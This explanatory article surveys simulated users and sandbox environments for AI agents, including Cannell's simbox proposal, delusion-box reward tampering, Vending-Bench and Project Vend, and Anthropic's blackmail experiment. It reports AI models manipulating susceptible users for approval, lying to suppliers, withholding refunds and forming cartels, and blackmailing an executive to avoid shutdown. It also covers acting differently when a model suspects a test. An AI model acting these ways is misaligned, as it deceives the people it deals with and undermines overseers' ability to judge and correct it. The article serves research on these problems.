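The Claude models saw only 200 of the 1,821 selected conversations, but real users' rates in that subset were almost the same.

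Luna pushed back as often when the assistant agreed with it as when the assistant challenged it. Its reaction depended more on whether the judge considered the assistant correct. After a challenge, Luna objected 21% of the time if the assistant was judged correct and 49% if not, compared with 19% and 24% for real users. Luna sometimes argued against the claim it was supposed to be making. In one conversation, the assistant agreed with a user's argument that nothing ever falls into a black hole. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna pointed out the flaw in it.

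An objection from Luna is a fairly good sign that the agent has made a mistake, much better than an objection from a real user. An agent trained with Luna might learn that giving in usually works, and then give in to real customers who are mistaken.

These results suggest that simulators are not always too agreeable. Four of the five models pushed back more often than people did. The two larger Claude models changed their behaviour after a challenge by about as much as people, though they objected far too often. These models are newer than the simulators in the τ-bench studies, and people chatting with an assistant may behave differently from customers who want something done.

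The finding about Luna depends partly on the definition of pushing back. In 21% of its messages after a challenge, Luna claimed that the assistant had misunderstood, often with the words "I meant", and Huang did not count these as objections. A check of 40 such messages suggested that about half were disguised insistence. Counting all the claims of misunderstanding as objections would remove the difference between Luna and real users. One of two alternative judges also found almost no difference. The finding that Luna reacts to errors more strongly than people do is firmer, because it held under every definition tried.

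### Customers who approve broken work

An agent that writes a web app or designs a poster needs feedback on its work. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the User-Sim Index, asked whether existing tests of user simulators would detect useless feedback.

Researchers took real sessions in which people worked with an agent and had a language model replay each user with a new agent. They then replayed the sessions with one of ten deliberate faults in the simulated user. Some simulated users approved work that contained errors, some favoured one particular agent, and others pursued the wrong goal or stopped too early. A good test should give the faulty users lower scores than the ordinary ones.

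Three existing sets of tests, SimulatorArena, VISTA and SWE-Together, each detected only five or six of the ten faults. None detected favouritism, even though it changed how the agents ranked. Their combined scores were higher for simulated users that approved broken work than for ordinary ones. A developer who used those scores to choose a simulator could end up with one that praises everything.

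The researchers' own tests caught all ten faults, but the researchers designed them after choosing the faults and counted a fault as caught if any one of several measures dropped reliably. The measures of group behaviour did no better than chance at distinguishing an ordinary group from one in which half or fewer of the users approved broken work.

The ordinary simulated users also sent more messages per session than real people do. Stopping too early partly hid this fault, because it made the average session length more realistic. That raised their scores on the measures of group behaviour, even though some users had left before checking the work.

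### Training for a simulated user's approval

An agent rewarded for a simulated user's approval will learn whatever behavior earns that approval. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll (who led the 2019 Overcooked study) and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models on positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive susceptible users.

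This happened even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, because the models learned to recognise those users and behaved normally with everyone else. Suppose flattering a user's bad idea wins approval from 2 users in 100 and annoys the other 98. A model that flatters everybody loses far more reward than it gains, while one that can tell the two groups apart wins approval from all 100. Training therefore rewards the model for learning who is susceptible, and a test on typical users would not reveal the problem.

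Williams and colleagues also tried ordinary safety training and using another language model to remove harmful replies from the training data. These measures helped in some settings, but in others they only made the manipulation subtler. The experiments used 2024 models and simulated people, and the researchers decided which people were susceptible. The results show that rewarding an agent for approval can teach it to manipulate people, but not how often it would do so with real customers or with newer models.

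Developers can avoid part of the problem by rewarding what the agent achieves instead of what the user thinks of it. Mi and colleagues rewarded their household agent when an object reached the right place, which the simulator could verify. They also rewarded it for asking up to three questions when several objects looked alike. With this reinforcement learning, success on tasks with vague instructions rose from 36.9% to 56.9%. The agent still depended on the simulated user for information, but pleasing that user earned it no reward.

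The simulated user matters more when it has to do the physical work. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an assistant sees what a simulated person sees and gives advice while that person cooks, tidies a home or changes phone settings. The researchers vary the person's skill, pace, trust in AI and tolerance of interruptions. They also schedule mistakes, such as skipping a step, to test whether the assistant notices. The simulator checks whether the person finishes the task in time.

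Researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, as a cooking assistant, with Gemini 3.7 Flash playing a novice cook. After 12 rounds of training updates, the success rate on kitchen tasks not used in training rose by 8.9 percentage points with Gemini 3.7 Flash still playing the cook. In a separate evaluation with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the cook, it rose by only 3.3 points. The assistant may have partly learned how to advise one particular model, but the two evaluations also differed in other ways and the training was short, so the cause remains uncertain.

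Switching to a different version of Gemini is a much smaller change than switching to a real cook. When the software has the simulated cook make a mistake, it also tells the cook about the mistake and explains that it is a test. The cook then judges whether the assistant has identified the mistake correctly. A real cook who has forgotten the salt doesn't know it, and may argue when the assistant points it out. In another part of the work, Zheng and colleagues found that their measure of advice quality agreed with human participants' preferences 78.5% of the time. That supports the measure, but it doesn't show that people would follow the advice as the simulated cooks did.

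### Attempts to build better simulated users

The easiest remedy is to tell the simulator to behave more like a person. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, instructing it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Usual instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
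| Messages that express uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages that show emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Average error in the agent's success rate | – | 18 points | 29 points |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulated customers became less polite, as intended. But they were unsure of themselves twice as often as people, and showed less emotion despite being told to be frustrated. The agent's success rate with them also predicted its success with people less well. The test covered only one set of instructions for one model, so better instructions might work. Seshadri and colleagues found that asking simulated customers to be less polite could reduce the error for some of the groups that the simulated customers had represented worst.

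Huang also gave the simulator, Luna, three real replies to imitate. This moved the overall rate of objections closer to that of real users, but Luna still objected about equally often whether the assistant had challenged it or agreed with it. Luna did better when told to use only the knowledge the user had shown and to pay attention to whether the assistant agreed. It argued less often against its own claims but still disputed challenges it considered wrong. However, the instructions named the behaviour the study was measuring, so Luna may simply have been following them.

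Other developers have fine-tuned models to act as users or to sound more human. Zhou and colleagues tested four of these models, which scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the User-Sim Index, below many general-purpose models. One of them, HumanLike-7B, scored 59.8, while Qwen2.5-7B, the model it was fine-tuned from, scored 69.5. Another, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent instead of acting as the user.

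Agents succeeded less often with all four simulators than with people. The researchers attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions, rather than to realistically difficult customers. An agent can't return the right item if the simulated customer has lost track of what it bought. All four were small models trained for other kinds of conversation, so their failure is weak evidence about what a large model could learn from real customer service records. Zhou's team chose not to train a simulator on conversations with their own 451 participants, so that they could keep those conversations as an independent test.

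Zhou, Hsu and colleagues instead built each simulated user from a profile of one real user, extracted from that person's session. The profile lists what the person wanted, their requirements, their way of writing and what would make them stop. In a comparison of six simulators on 351 real sessions, this one came closest to the real users, both as a group and individually. But the simulator from SimulatorArena produced a ranking of agents closer to the one based on real users' reactions. As with the driver models that Jiang and colleagues tested, the most lifelike simulator was not the most useful for every purpose. A developer who only needs to choose between two agents might do better with SimulatorArena's less lifelike users.

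## A proposal to raise agents among simulated people they take to be real

Developers use simulated customers and drivers to test whether an agent can do a job. *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (Jacob Cannell, 2022) proposes using a whole simulated society to test how an agent treats others once it has power over them. The post appeared on the online forum LessWrong, where it is known as *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*. A simbox, short for simulation sandbox, is a sealed, game-like world where agents grow up without knowing about the world outside or learning that anyone is judging them. The post presents an argument and a rough design but reports no experiment.

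### The case for a sealed world

Cannell expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, to come from deep learning and to work much like a brain. He argues that what such a system can do depends mostly on what it has had the chance to learn. A genius raised in a village in 400 BCE might at best become a Plato, but would more likely become a farmer. He concludes that developers could test a powerful design safely as long as they kept modern knowledge, and above all the internet, away from it.

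An agent that has to cooperate and compete with others must learn to predict them, so it will learn what they want. Cannell considers this easy. He thinks it is hard to get the agent to act on what others want, because it needs a selfish drive to learn anything in the first place. He calls this drive empowerment, roughly the ability to influence the future. One formal version measures how much information an agent's actions carry about what it will observe later. An agent that can reliably reach any of four rooms has an empowerment of log₂ 4, or 2 bits, while an agent locked in one room has none.

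As the agent matures, its design should connect its own goals to its model of what others want, or of what would empower them. If the connection forms too early, the agent may not yet understand the world or the people in it. If it forms too late, the agent may already be powerful and selfish. Cannell therefore wants to test many designs in simulation, as engineers now do with nuclear weapons.

The simplest simbox would be a text adventure run by a language model. Later ones would look more like Minecraft, and the most advanced would be lifelike fantasy worlds where magic replaces technology, so a spell could stand in for a nuclear weapon. Some inhabitants would be other agents under test, and the software would generate the rest as background characters.

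Panels of people would watch the agents and score how well they treated others. In the most demanding test, an agent that wins control of its world can either die to bring everyone else back to life and give them lasting power, or rule forever while everyone else stays dead. Developers could also copy the other agents, including dead ones, out of several worlds and ask which winner's world they would prefer to live in.

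Developers would mainly use the scores to choose between architectures, meaning designs for the network and the way it learns. Most agents would never leave the simbox. Developers would instead use the best architecture to train a new agent outside it.

### Why the agents must not know

Escape is harder for agents that don't know they are in a simulation. But Cannell cares more about how their ignorance affects the test, because an agent that knows it is being judged has a selfish reason to behave well.

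Suppose half the agents are altruistic and half are selfish, and each can save a village at some cost to itself. Suppose also that the altruists save it 95% of the time, while the selfish agents, who think nobody is watching, save it 10% of the time. If an agent saves the village, the probability that it is altruistic rises from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. Now suppose the selfish agents suspect a test and save the village 90% of the time. The probability then rises only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%, so the judges learn almost nothing from seeing an agent save the village.

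Religion could have the same effect. An agent that expects a god to reward kindness after death also has a selfish reason to be kind, and Cannell notes that human societies have repeatedly developed such beliefs. He considers this a bigger problem than agents discovering the simulation. He proposes designing worlds whose inhabitants don't believe in divine judgement, or believe that it depends on arbitrary rules that have little to do with helping others. He takes some encouragement from Confucianism, in which the afterlife had little importance.

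### The happiness variable

A simpler way to produce kind agents would be to reward them for making simulated people happy. Suppose each villager has a happiness variable from 0 to 100, and the agent's reward is the amount by which it rises. If the agent brings bread to a hungry villager and the variable rises from 40 to 55, the agent receives a reward of 15.

At least three goals would lead an agent to bring the bread.

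| What the agent aims for | In the simulated village | In a real home |
|---|---|---|
| The person is better off | Brings bread | Brings food |
| The happiness variable is high | Brings bread | Finds no such variable, and may pursue the nearest equivalent |
| Its own reading of the variable is high | Brings bread | May alter the reading |

If all three goals produce the same actions throughout training, they earn the same rewards, so nothing in the data favours the first one, and more training of the same kind won't change that.

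The two goals lead to different actions outside the village because the agent has new options there. Suppose a care company records each resident's satisfaction from 1 to 5 in an app, and the agent treats this score as the closest match to the old variable. Cooking dinner would raise the score from 3 to 4, but editing the record would raise it to 5. An agent that aims to help people would cook dinner, while one that aims for a high score would edit the record. The village had no records to edit, so testing an agent there could not have shown which goal it had.

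Engineers could add cases where raising a villager's happiness variable conflicts with helping the villager, such as a potion that raises the variable by 30 but makes the villager ill. But if the reward is still the happiness variable, training will favour the potion and teach the wrong goal. The engineers need some other measure of whether the villager is better off. They could add a health variable, but the agent could then learn to raise both numbers without learning to help.

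Cannell's design avoids the most direct form of this problem. Human judges score the agents, but the agents never receive the scores, so they cannot learn to please the judges by trial and error. Developers would still keep the designs that scored well, however, including any whose agents merely looked kind. This selection would be a slower version of the process by which language models learned to manipulate simulated users for approval.

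Cannell's main safeguard is to let judges inspect the agents' thoughts, though he concedes that doing so for every important decision may be too expensive. In *Review: LOVE in a simbox*, Peter McCluskey (2022) finds much of the proposal promising but doubts that an agent's inner monologue would translate easily into English.

### The delusion box

The third goal in the table, a high reading, has an older literature. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. At each step *t*, the world sends an observation *e*ₜ, but the agent sees

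*o*ₜ = *d*ₜ(*e*ₜ),

where *d*ₜ is a program the agent has chosen. At first the program changes nothing. The agent can replace it with one that always shows the maximum reward.

For an agent that seeks reward, the calculation is short. Let *P* be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and let *r* be the average reward it expects without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least *P*, because the agent gets a reward of 1 if the box works. Not using it is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), which generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The first value is greater when

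*P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent will use the box by the time it is more than two-thirds sure it has one.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would use the box too. One has a goal defined by its observations, so it can show itself the observations that count as success. The other tries to predict what it will see next, so it can show itself something predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to avoid relying on the box, because observations it invents teach it nothing about the world. They conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for AGI. But an agent can be curious about people without caring about them, and it might learn a great deal from harming someone.

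They also consider agents whose code the outside world can change. Once a reward-seeking agent has a box that supplies the maximum reward, it only needs to keep running unchanged. In a simplified case, they show that the best such agent behaves exactly like one designed only to survive. They suggest that a goal-seeking agent could find safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

These results concern ideal agents that no computer could run, and Ring and Orseau present most of them as "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs. They also assume that the agent has already explored enough to be fairly sure the box exists. The paper gives a good reason to expect that a capable agent which values only its reward signal would tamper with that signal if it could. It does not show that training produces agents with that goal, and a network trained on rewards may learn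 to value bread, praise, or something nobody has thought of instead.

### Goals about the world

People usually want an agent to change something in the world, but engineers train it through what it senses. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveys eight research areas, including this problem, which it calls environmental goals. The article *Environmental goals* on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, gives the example of an agent that is meant to put one apricot on a plate. The agent receives video of the room and a reward when a human observer presses a button. It never has direct access to the apricot, so the same training could fit a goal about the apricot, the video or the button.

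Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, describes the open problem of how an AI shown healthy patients could acquire a goal about the patients themselves when it receives only pixels from a webcam. Logically, data on which two goals agree cannot distinguish between them, so experiments are needed to find out which goal a particular network will learn.

One proposed way to stop an agent from tampering with its own reward is to define its goal in terms of its model of the world instead of its observations. Bill Hibbard, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, considers this the natural approach. If the model predicts that a patient is still ill, the agent gains nothing from a doctored picture of a healthy patient. Hibbard adds that the model must be accurate, because someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

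This helps with the third goal in the table but not the second. In a simulated village, the happiness variable is a real part of the environment, and an accurate model would include it. So an agent could pursue a goal about its world, without wanting to deceive itself, and still have the wrong goal.

### Whether good behaviour would carry over

Cannell's agents would learn what other people are from AI agents and generated characters. One worry is that their values would then apply only to those agents and characters. Cannell replies partly that AGI will resemble humans because it will grow up in a human-like culture. He also argues that an agent that aims to empower people doesn't need a detailed model of their values, since health, money and freedom are useful for most purposes.

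McCluskey thinks Cannell expects too much resemblance. He is willing to believe that empowerment captures more than 95% of human activity, but says an agent that maximised what it saw as his empowerment wouldn't necessarily help him. Someone who gives up a well-paid job to care for a parent has fewer options afterwards, so an agent devoted to that person's empowerment might try to stop them.

The number of inhabitants matters too. McCluskey thinks a small village could reveal many kinds of psychopathy, but not how an agent treats outsiders. Cannell replies that games already generate vast populations with little computation. But he also estimates that a cluster of 1,000 graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 full agents in real time only if they shared most of their memories and skills. An agent's kindness to near-copies of itself is weak evidence that it would be kind to strangers. Spreading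 the copies across parallel worlds would keep them from meeting, but would leave fewer full agents in each world. The other inhabitants would be background characters, whose behaviour might be too simple to provoke the conflicts needed to test an agent.

Unlike the agents in the simbox, a new agent trained outside it would learn about computers, simulations and safety tests. Cannell hopes that many runs of varying complexity would reveal trends that predict how a design behaves after release. But if all those runs used ignorant agents, the trends would provide little evidence of how knowing it is being tested changes an agent's behaviour. McCluskey raises the possibility that an agent would be less ambitious in a world with few resources than in ours.

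Cannell would also let a few especially promising agents leave the simulation. An agent that left would learn that everyone it grew up with had lived in a simulation, and could reasonably suspect that its new world was another one. It might then treat real people as if they were simulated, even though its upbringing was meant to make it treat everyone well.

### Whether the agents would notice

An agent in a simbox would have no word for a computer, and Cannell thinks it would be much less able than we are to work out that it lived in a simulation. Some people have argued that an AGI could detect a simulation from details such as the behaviour of stock markets. McCluskey finds this far-fetched, because recognising a fake market takes experience with real ones.

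McCluskey worries more about the size of the world. If it appears to contain enough matter for planet-sized computers, an agent may try to build one and find that the simulation can't support it. Cannell replies that minds in a simbox would not be made of matter and that its physics would not allow computers at all. This removes this clue that the world is simulated, but makes the world less like ours. McCluskey is fairly confident that researchers could prevent escapes if that were their top priority, and moderately worried about what would happen if they had to trade it off against other goals.

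Current language models suit the proposal poorly because they learn from internet text, which is full of references to computers and AI tests. Some models remark during a test that they seem to be in one. Developers would have to do without most of this text, though it supplies much of the general knowledge that agents like SIMA 2 start with. Cannell thinks simboxes could be cheap because developers need many experimental training runs anyway, and might have to add only one final run outside the simulation. McCluskey doubts that simboxes would be a competitive way to train AGI and expects computing costs to make the approach fail by default.

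Even a text adventure could give an agent ideas its designers had tried to keep out. The language model running it would probably have been trained on ordinary human writing, and a single mention of a telephone could be enough. McCluskey asks how much fiction security-minded people would have to write to fill many such worlds safely.

### What developers might owe the inhabitants

If the agents resemble people closely enough for the test to work, they may also be able to suffer. Developers would deceive them all their lives and place them in a harsh world where many die. The background characters have a weaker claim to moral concern if they are only the simulator's predictions of what a person would do, but a sufficiently detailed prediction might not be clearly different from a person.

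Cannell takes our obligations to these agents seriously but gives priority to preventing human extinction. He writes that it will be a good day when those obligations weigh as heavily as the danger of extinction, because most of the risk will have passed. In the meantime, he suggests some cheap concessions, such as having developers archive every agent of moral worth and bring it back later. He estimates that a mind as efficient as a human brain would need about 10 watts, or roughly $10 of electricity a year. At that price, running 100 billion of them would cost about $1 trillion a year.

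Archiving would also matter during the tests, because Cannell's plan includes shutting down unproductive worlds to free computing power. If the inhabitants have moral standing, deleting them may amount to killing them, while storing them may be closer to suspending their lives. But the organisation running the worlds might not keep its promise to preserve them, for example if it goes bankrupt.

He also suggests avoiding pain or partly faking it. That would make the simbox less cruel but could weaken the test. If an agent could tell that its neighbour's pain was fake, walking past would reveal little about how it would treat someone who was really hurt.

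## A simulated shop and a real one

Cannell wanted to judge agents that did not know they lived in a simulation. Language models that run simulated businesses often infer that they are in one, and some mention it while deciding whether to refund a customer. Many of the published examples come from Vending-Bench, a test in which a model manages a simulated vending machine. The company behind the test has also put models in charge of real machines, so their behavior in the two settings can be compared.

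### How Vending-Bench works

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tests whether models can keep acting sensibly through a long series of simple jobs, such as ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong. In some, the model misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, then fell into a "meltdown" loop from which it rarely recovered. In one such run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to report the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

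Lukas Petersson runs Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents. The current version of its vending machine test, *Vending-Bench 2*, gives a model $500 to run a simulated machine for one simulated year. The model finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates with them by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and sets the prices. The run ends early if the model fails to pay its daily fee for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

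Some simulated suppliers quote absurd prices or deliver something other than what they promised, and reliable ones may go out of business. Customers can write in at any time to demand a refund. Sales depend on the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price, among other things. According to its instructions, the model will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance at the end of the year.

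In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but each is scored separately. The agents know that their rivals are AIs, but not which models they are, because each goes by a human name.

Models still earn much less than a skilled person might. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. GPT-6 Astra, which led the table in September 2026, averaged $15,515, about a quarter of that.

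### How the models treated customers, suppliers and rivals

Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged just over $8,000 in five solo runs, compared with just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. Some of its methods would get a real shopkeeper into trouble. According to Inc., it offered a customer a $3.50 refund but, after further reasoning, kept the money. In its review of the year, it listed refund avoidance among its successes. According to the website Claude World, it also falsely told a supplier that it bought from nobody else, and got a 40% discount.

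In the Arena, Opus 4.6 organised a price agreement that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later in the simulation.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and found no case of it deceiving anyone. But it earned less than its predecessors and was much easier to cheat. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership".

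Claude Fable 5 went back to some of the old tactics. It falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price, and it planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose price agreements, which Opus 4.8 accepted but GPT-5.5 never did. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but a larger share of its emails also concerned coordination.

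Fable 5's conduct didn't bring it success. It finished last in the Arena and, when running a machine alone, earned less than Opus 4.7.

Opus 5 then set a new record for solo runs, averaging $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) presents this as a competition result, but according to the Japanese site TechFeed, Opus 5 averaged about $7,000 in the Arena, second to GPT-5.6 Sol's average of about $7,400. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, made about $3,200. Over six Arena runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. After dropping one agreement with Kimi K3, Opus 5 didn't tell it for a week, while Kimi K3 kept losing sales to cheaper machines.

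GPT-5.6 Sol did not deal fairly either. It proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for a drink that cost $1.50, then immediately charged $2.14.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) tested three newer models in September. Models often misremember prices, so the paper counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, Opus 5.5 lied when it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its old distributor's prices.

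The table shows earnings from solo runs and the conduct that Andon Labs reported from solo and Arena runs. Each balance is the average of five or six solo runs.

| Model | Balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for, but did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games and invented quotes |
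| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds, but did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about thirty times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Formed a cartel, lied to suppliers and withheld refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted true prices to suppliers and accepted no price agreements |

A model therefore doesn't have to cheat to do well. The highest earner was honest, and Opus 4.6 made only about $500 more than GPT-5.5, less than the margin of error that Andon Labs gives for either model. This comparison doesn't rule out that cheating raises earnings, because the models also differ in how well they choose products and plan deliveries. To measure what Opus 5 gained from its lies, researchers would have to run it again without letting it lie.

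### Why misconduct could pay in the simulation

The shop's design gives a model few reasons to treat anyone well. A real customer who doesn't get a refund may stop coming or warn colleagues. Andon Labs' list of influences on sales doesn't include past treatment of customers, and Opus 5 reasoned in one run that ignoring refund requests had no clear penalty. If it was right, a $3.50 refund only lowered its score by $3.50. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds in the six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. If both figures are totals, the difference is about $108 a run, which is small compared with a balance of $7,000.

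Arena customers also nearly always buy from the cheapest machine. Suppose three machines sell 90 cans a day between them, each can costs $1.50, and all three charge $2.15 (the sales figure is invented). Each machine sells 30 cans and makes $19.50. If one cuts its price by a cent, it could sell all 90 cans and make $57.60. This makes an agreement to keep prices up very valuable, and breaking one even more valuable. People at a real office might not walk to another machine to save a cent, so a model's Arena record may overstate how often it would be tempted to make or break such agreements there.

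Agents could report a rival to the management, but every report got an automatic reply saying it "may or may not be acted upon", and nothing followed. TechRepublic reasonably compares this to a company whose complaints procedure changes nothing. However, Opus 5's conduct here is weak evidence of how it would behave if someone enforced the rules.

Lies to suppliers worked for a more ordinary reason. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier it was paying $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the false price. Real buyers sometimes get away with bluffs like this too, though a real supplier might ask to see the invoice.

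### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic called this a logical next step after Vending-Bench, meant to test how simulated results carried over to the physical world. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers through Slack.

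The simulated customers bought snacks and occasionally complained, while Anthropic's employees haggled, made jokes and tried to find out what Claudius would agree to. One employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others wanted cubes too. Claudius bought a batch and sold them at a loss. Employees also talked it into offering discount codes, and it gave some items away.

An employee questioned the point of a staff discount when nearly all the shop's customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discounts, but within days it was offering them again. It also missed chances to make money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink, which sold for $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

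The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded it would not hire Claudius for the job. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to do what customers asked.

Claudius's main fault was giving customers too much, almost the opposite of the fault Opus 4.6 later showed in simulation. The two models were about a year apart and had different instructions, and the real customers could argue back in a chat channel, so the contrast doesn't show that Claude models treat real people more generously than simulated ones. Running the same model in both settings would be a fairer comparison.

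Claudius was also confused about its own situation. It once told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge quoted by Futurism, says models have since gone from a "slightly dreamy, confused state" to a good grasp of what is going on. This should make them better at running a shop and at detecting when the shop is simulated.

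### Later shops

Anthropic and Andon Labs continued the project with newer Claude models, better tools for tracking costs and stock, and a second agent that acted as chief executive. In most weeks, the shop no longer lost money. IntuitionLabs points out that the model, instructions, tools and roles all changed together, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them.

Customers kept raising situations that no simulator had included. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions later at a price fixed in advance, and the agents were willing until someone pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures trading. An agent could practise ordinary snack sales for years without encountering this problem.

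A similar shop at the *Wall Street Journal* started with $1,000. One agent ran it and another was chief executive. The agents ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the business ran out of money.

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says customers tried to fool the agents several times a day. The shops are therefore a hard test of gullibility but a less realistic picture of ordinary trade. Like the Overcooked players who spent their games trying to break their partner, these customers knew they were dealing with an AI and lost little if a trick failed. An agent in a railway station would probably meet fewer people who wanted a tungsten cube and more who wanted a drink without a conversation.

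Some of the difficulties in Vending-Bench 2, including dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, came from these deployments. This resembles the Google table tennis team's cycle, in which real play improved the simulated player. But Andon Labs has not published a comparison of how often its simulated and real customers complain, bargain or return, so it is hard to say how much more realistic the simulation has become.

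The company now also lets models start their own real businesses. Eight of the businesses listed in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. One of them offers funeral programmes printed at short notice. These results are poor compared with the profits in Vending-Bench, but the simulated vending machine comes with customers who already want what it sells, while a model with a new website has to find them.

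### Whether belief in a simulation caused the conduct

In a Sky News report reprinted in Gay Pages' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), Andon Labs' researchers suggest that Opus 4.6 behaved as it did because it had probably realised it was in a simulation. They say models can misbehave when they believe they are in one.

Some of the models' remarks support this. Fable 5 considered not paying a customer because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 wondered whether price coordination counted as collusion, noted that the simulation allowed it, and raised its prices by about 34%.

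Other remarks point the opposite way. Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down a price agreement because it was probably against the rules, and Andon Labs thinks it was worried about penalties programmed into the simulation. If so, suspecting a simulation made the model behave better. Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing early in one run as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, after competition had cut its profits, it proposed a price agreement and reasoned that it could pass as "market stabilization". It had already believed the shop was simulated when it objected to price-fixing, so that belief alone doesn't explain the change.

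The shop runs can't settle the question, because Andon Labs did not tell some models that the shop was real and others that it wasn't. The instructions are an obvious alternative explanation. They made the bank balance the only measure of success, and Opus 4.6 was told to do whatever it took to maximise that balance. A model might take this as permission to lie in any shop, real or simulated. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test in which a clear instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour in all the models tested. This suggests that an instruction to deal honestly could change the shop results too.

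One defence of the models is that they were playing a game. Nobody calls a poker player dishonest for bluffing, and an assistant that is honest at work could reasonably bluff in a game where everyone expects it. According to TechFeed, Petersson responds that nobody has shown that models can tell a benchmark from a real business as people can tell a video game from real life. The defence works only if the model correctly judges whether it is in a game, and some agents misjudged this in security tests in 2026. It is also weaker for refunds than for bluffing, because a customer who complains about a faulty drink has not agreed to take part in a game where deception is expected.

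### A blackmail test that points the other way

A 2025 experiment found that a model misbehaved more often when it said its situation was real. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the job of handling email at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. In one version, the researchers asked the model to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test, then sorted the runs by its answer. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested.

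These figures are the reverse of what we would expect if believing in a simulation generally made models behave worse. They make more sense if "this is a simulation" can mean two things to a model. One is that nobody will be hurt, which removes a reason to behave well. The other is that somebody is watching and will judge the result, which may add a reason to behave well or badly, depending on what the model thinks the judge wants. In Vending-Bench, the model is instructed that the judge wants money. In the blackmail scenario, a model that suspects a test can easily guess that the testers hope it won't blackmail anyone. Cannell tried to solve this problem by keeping his agents from knowing they were in a simulation.

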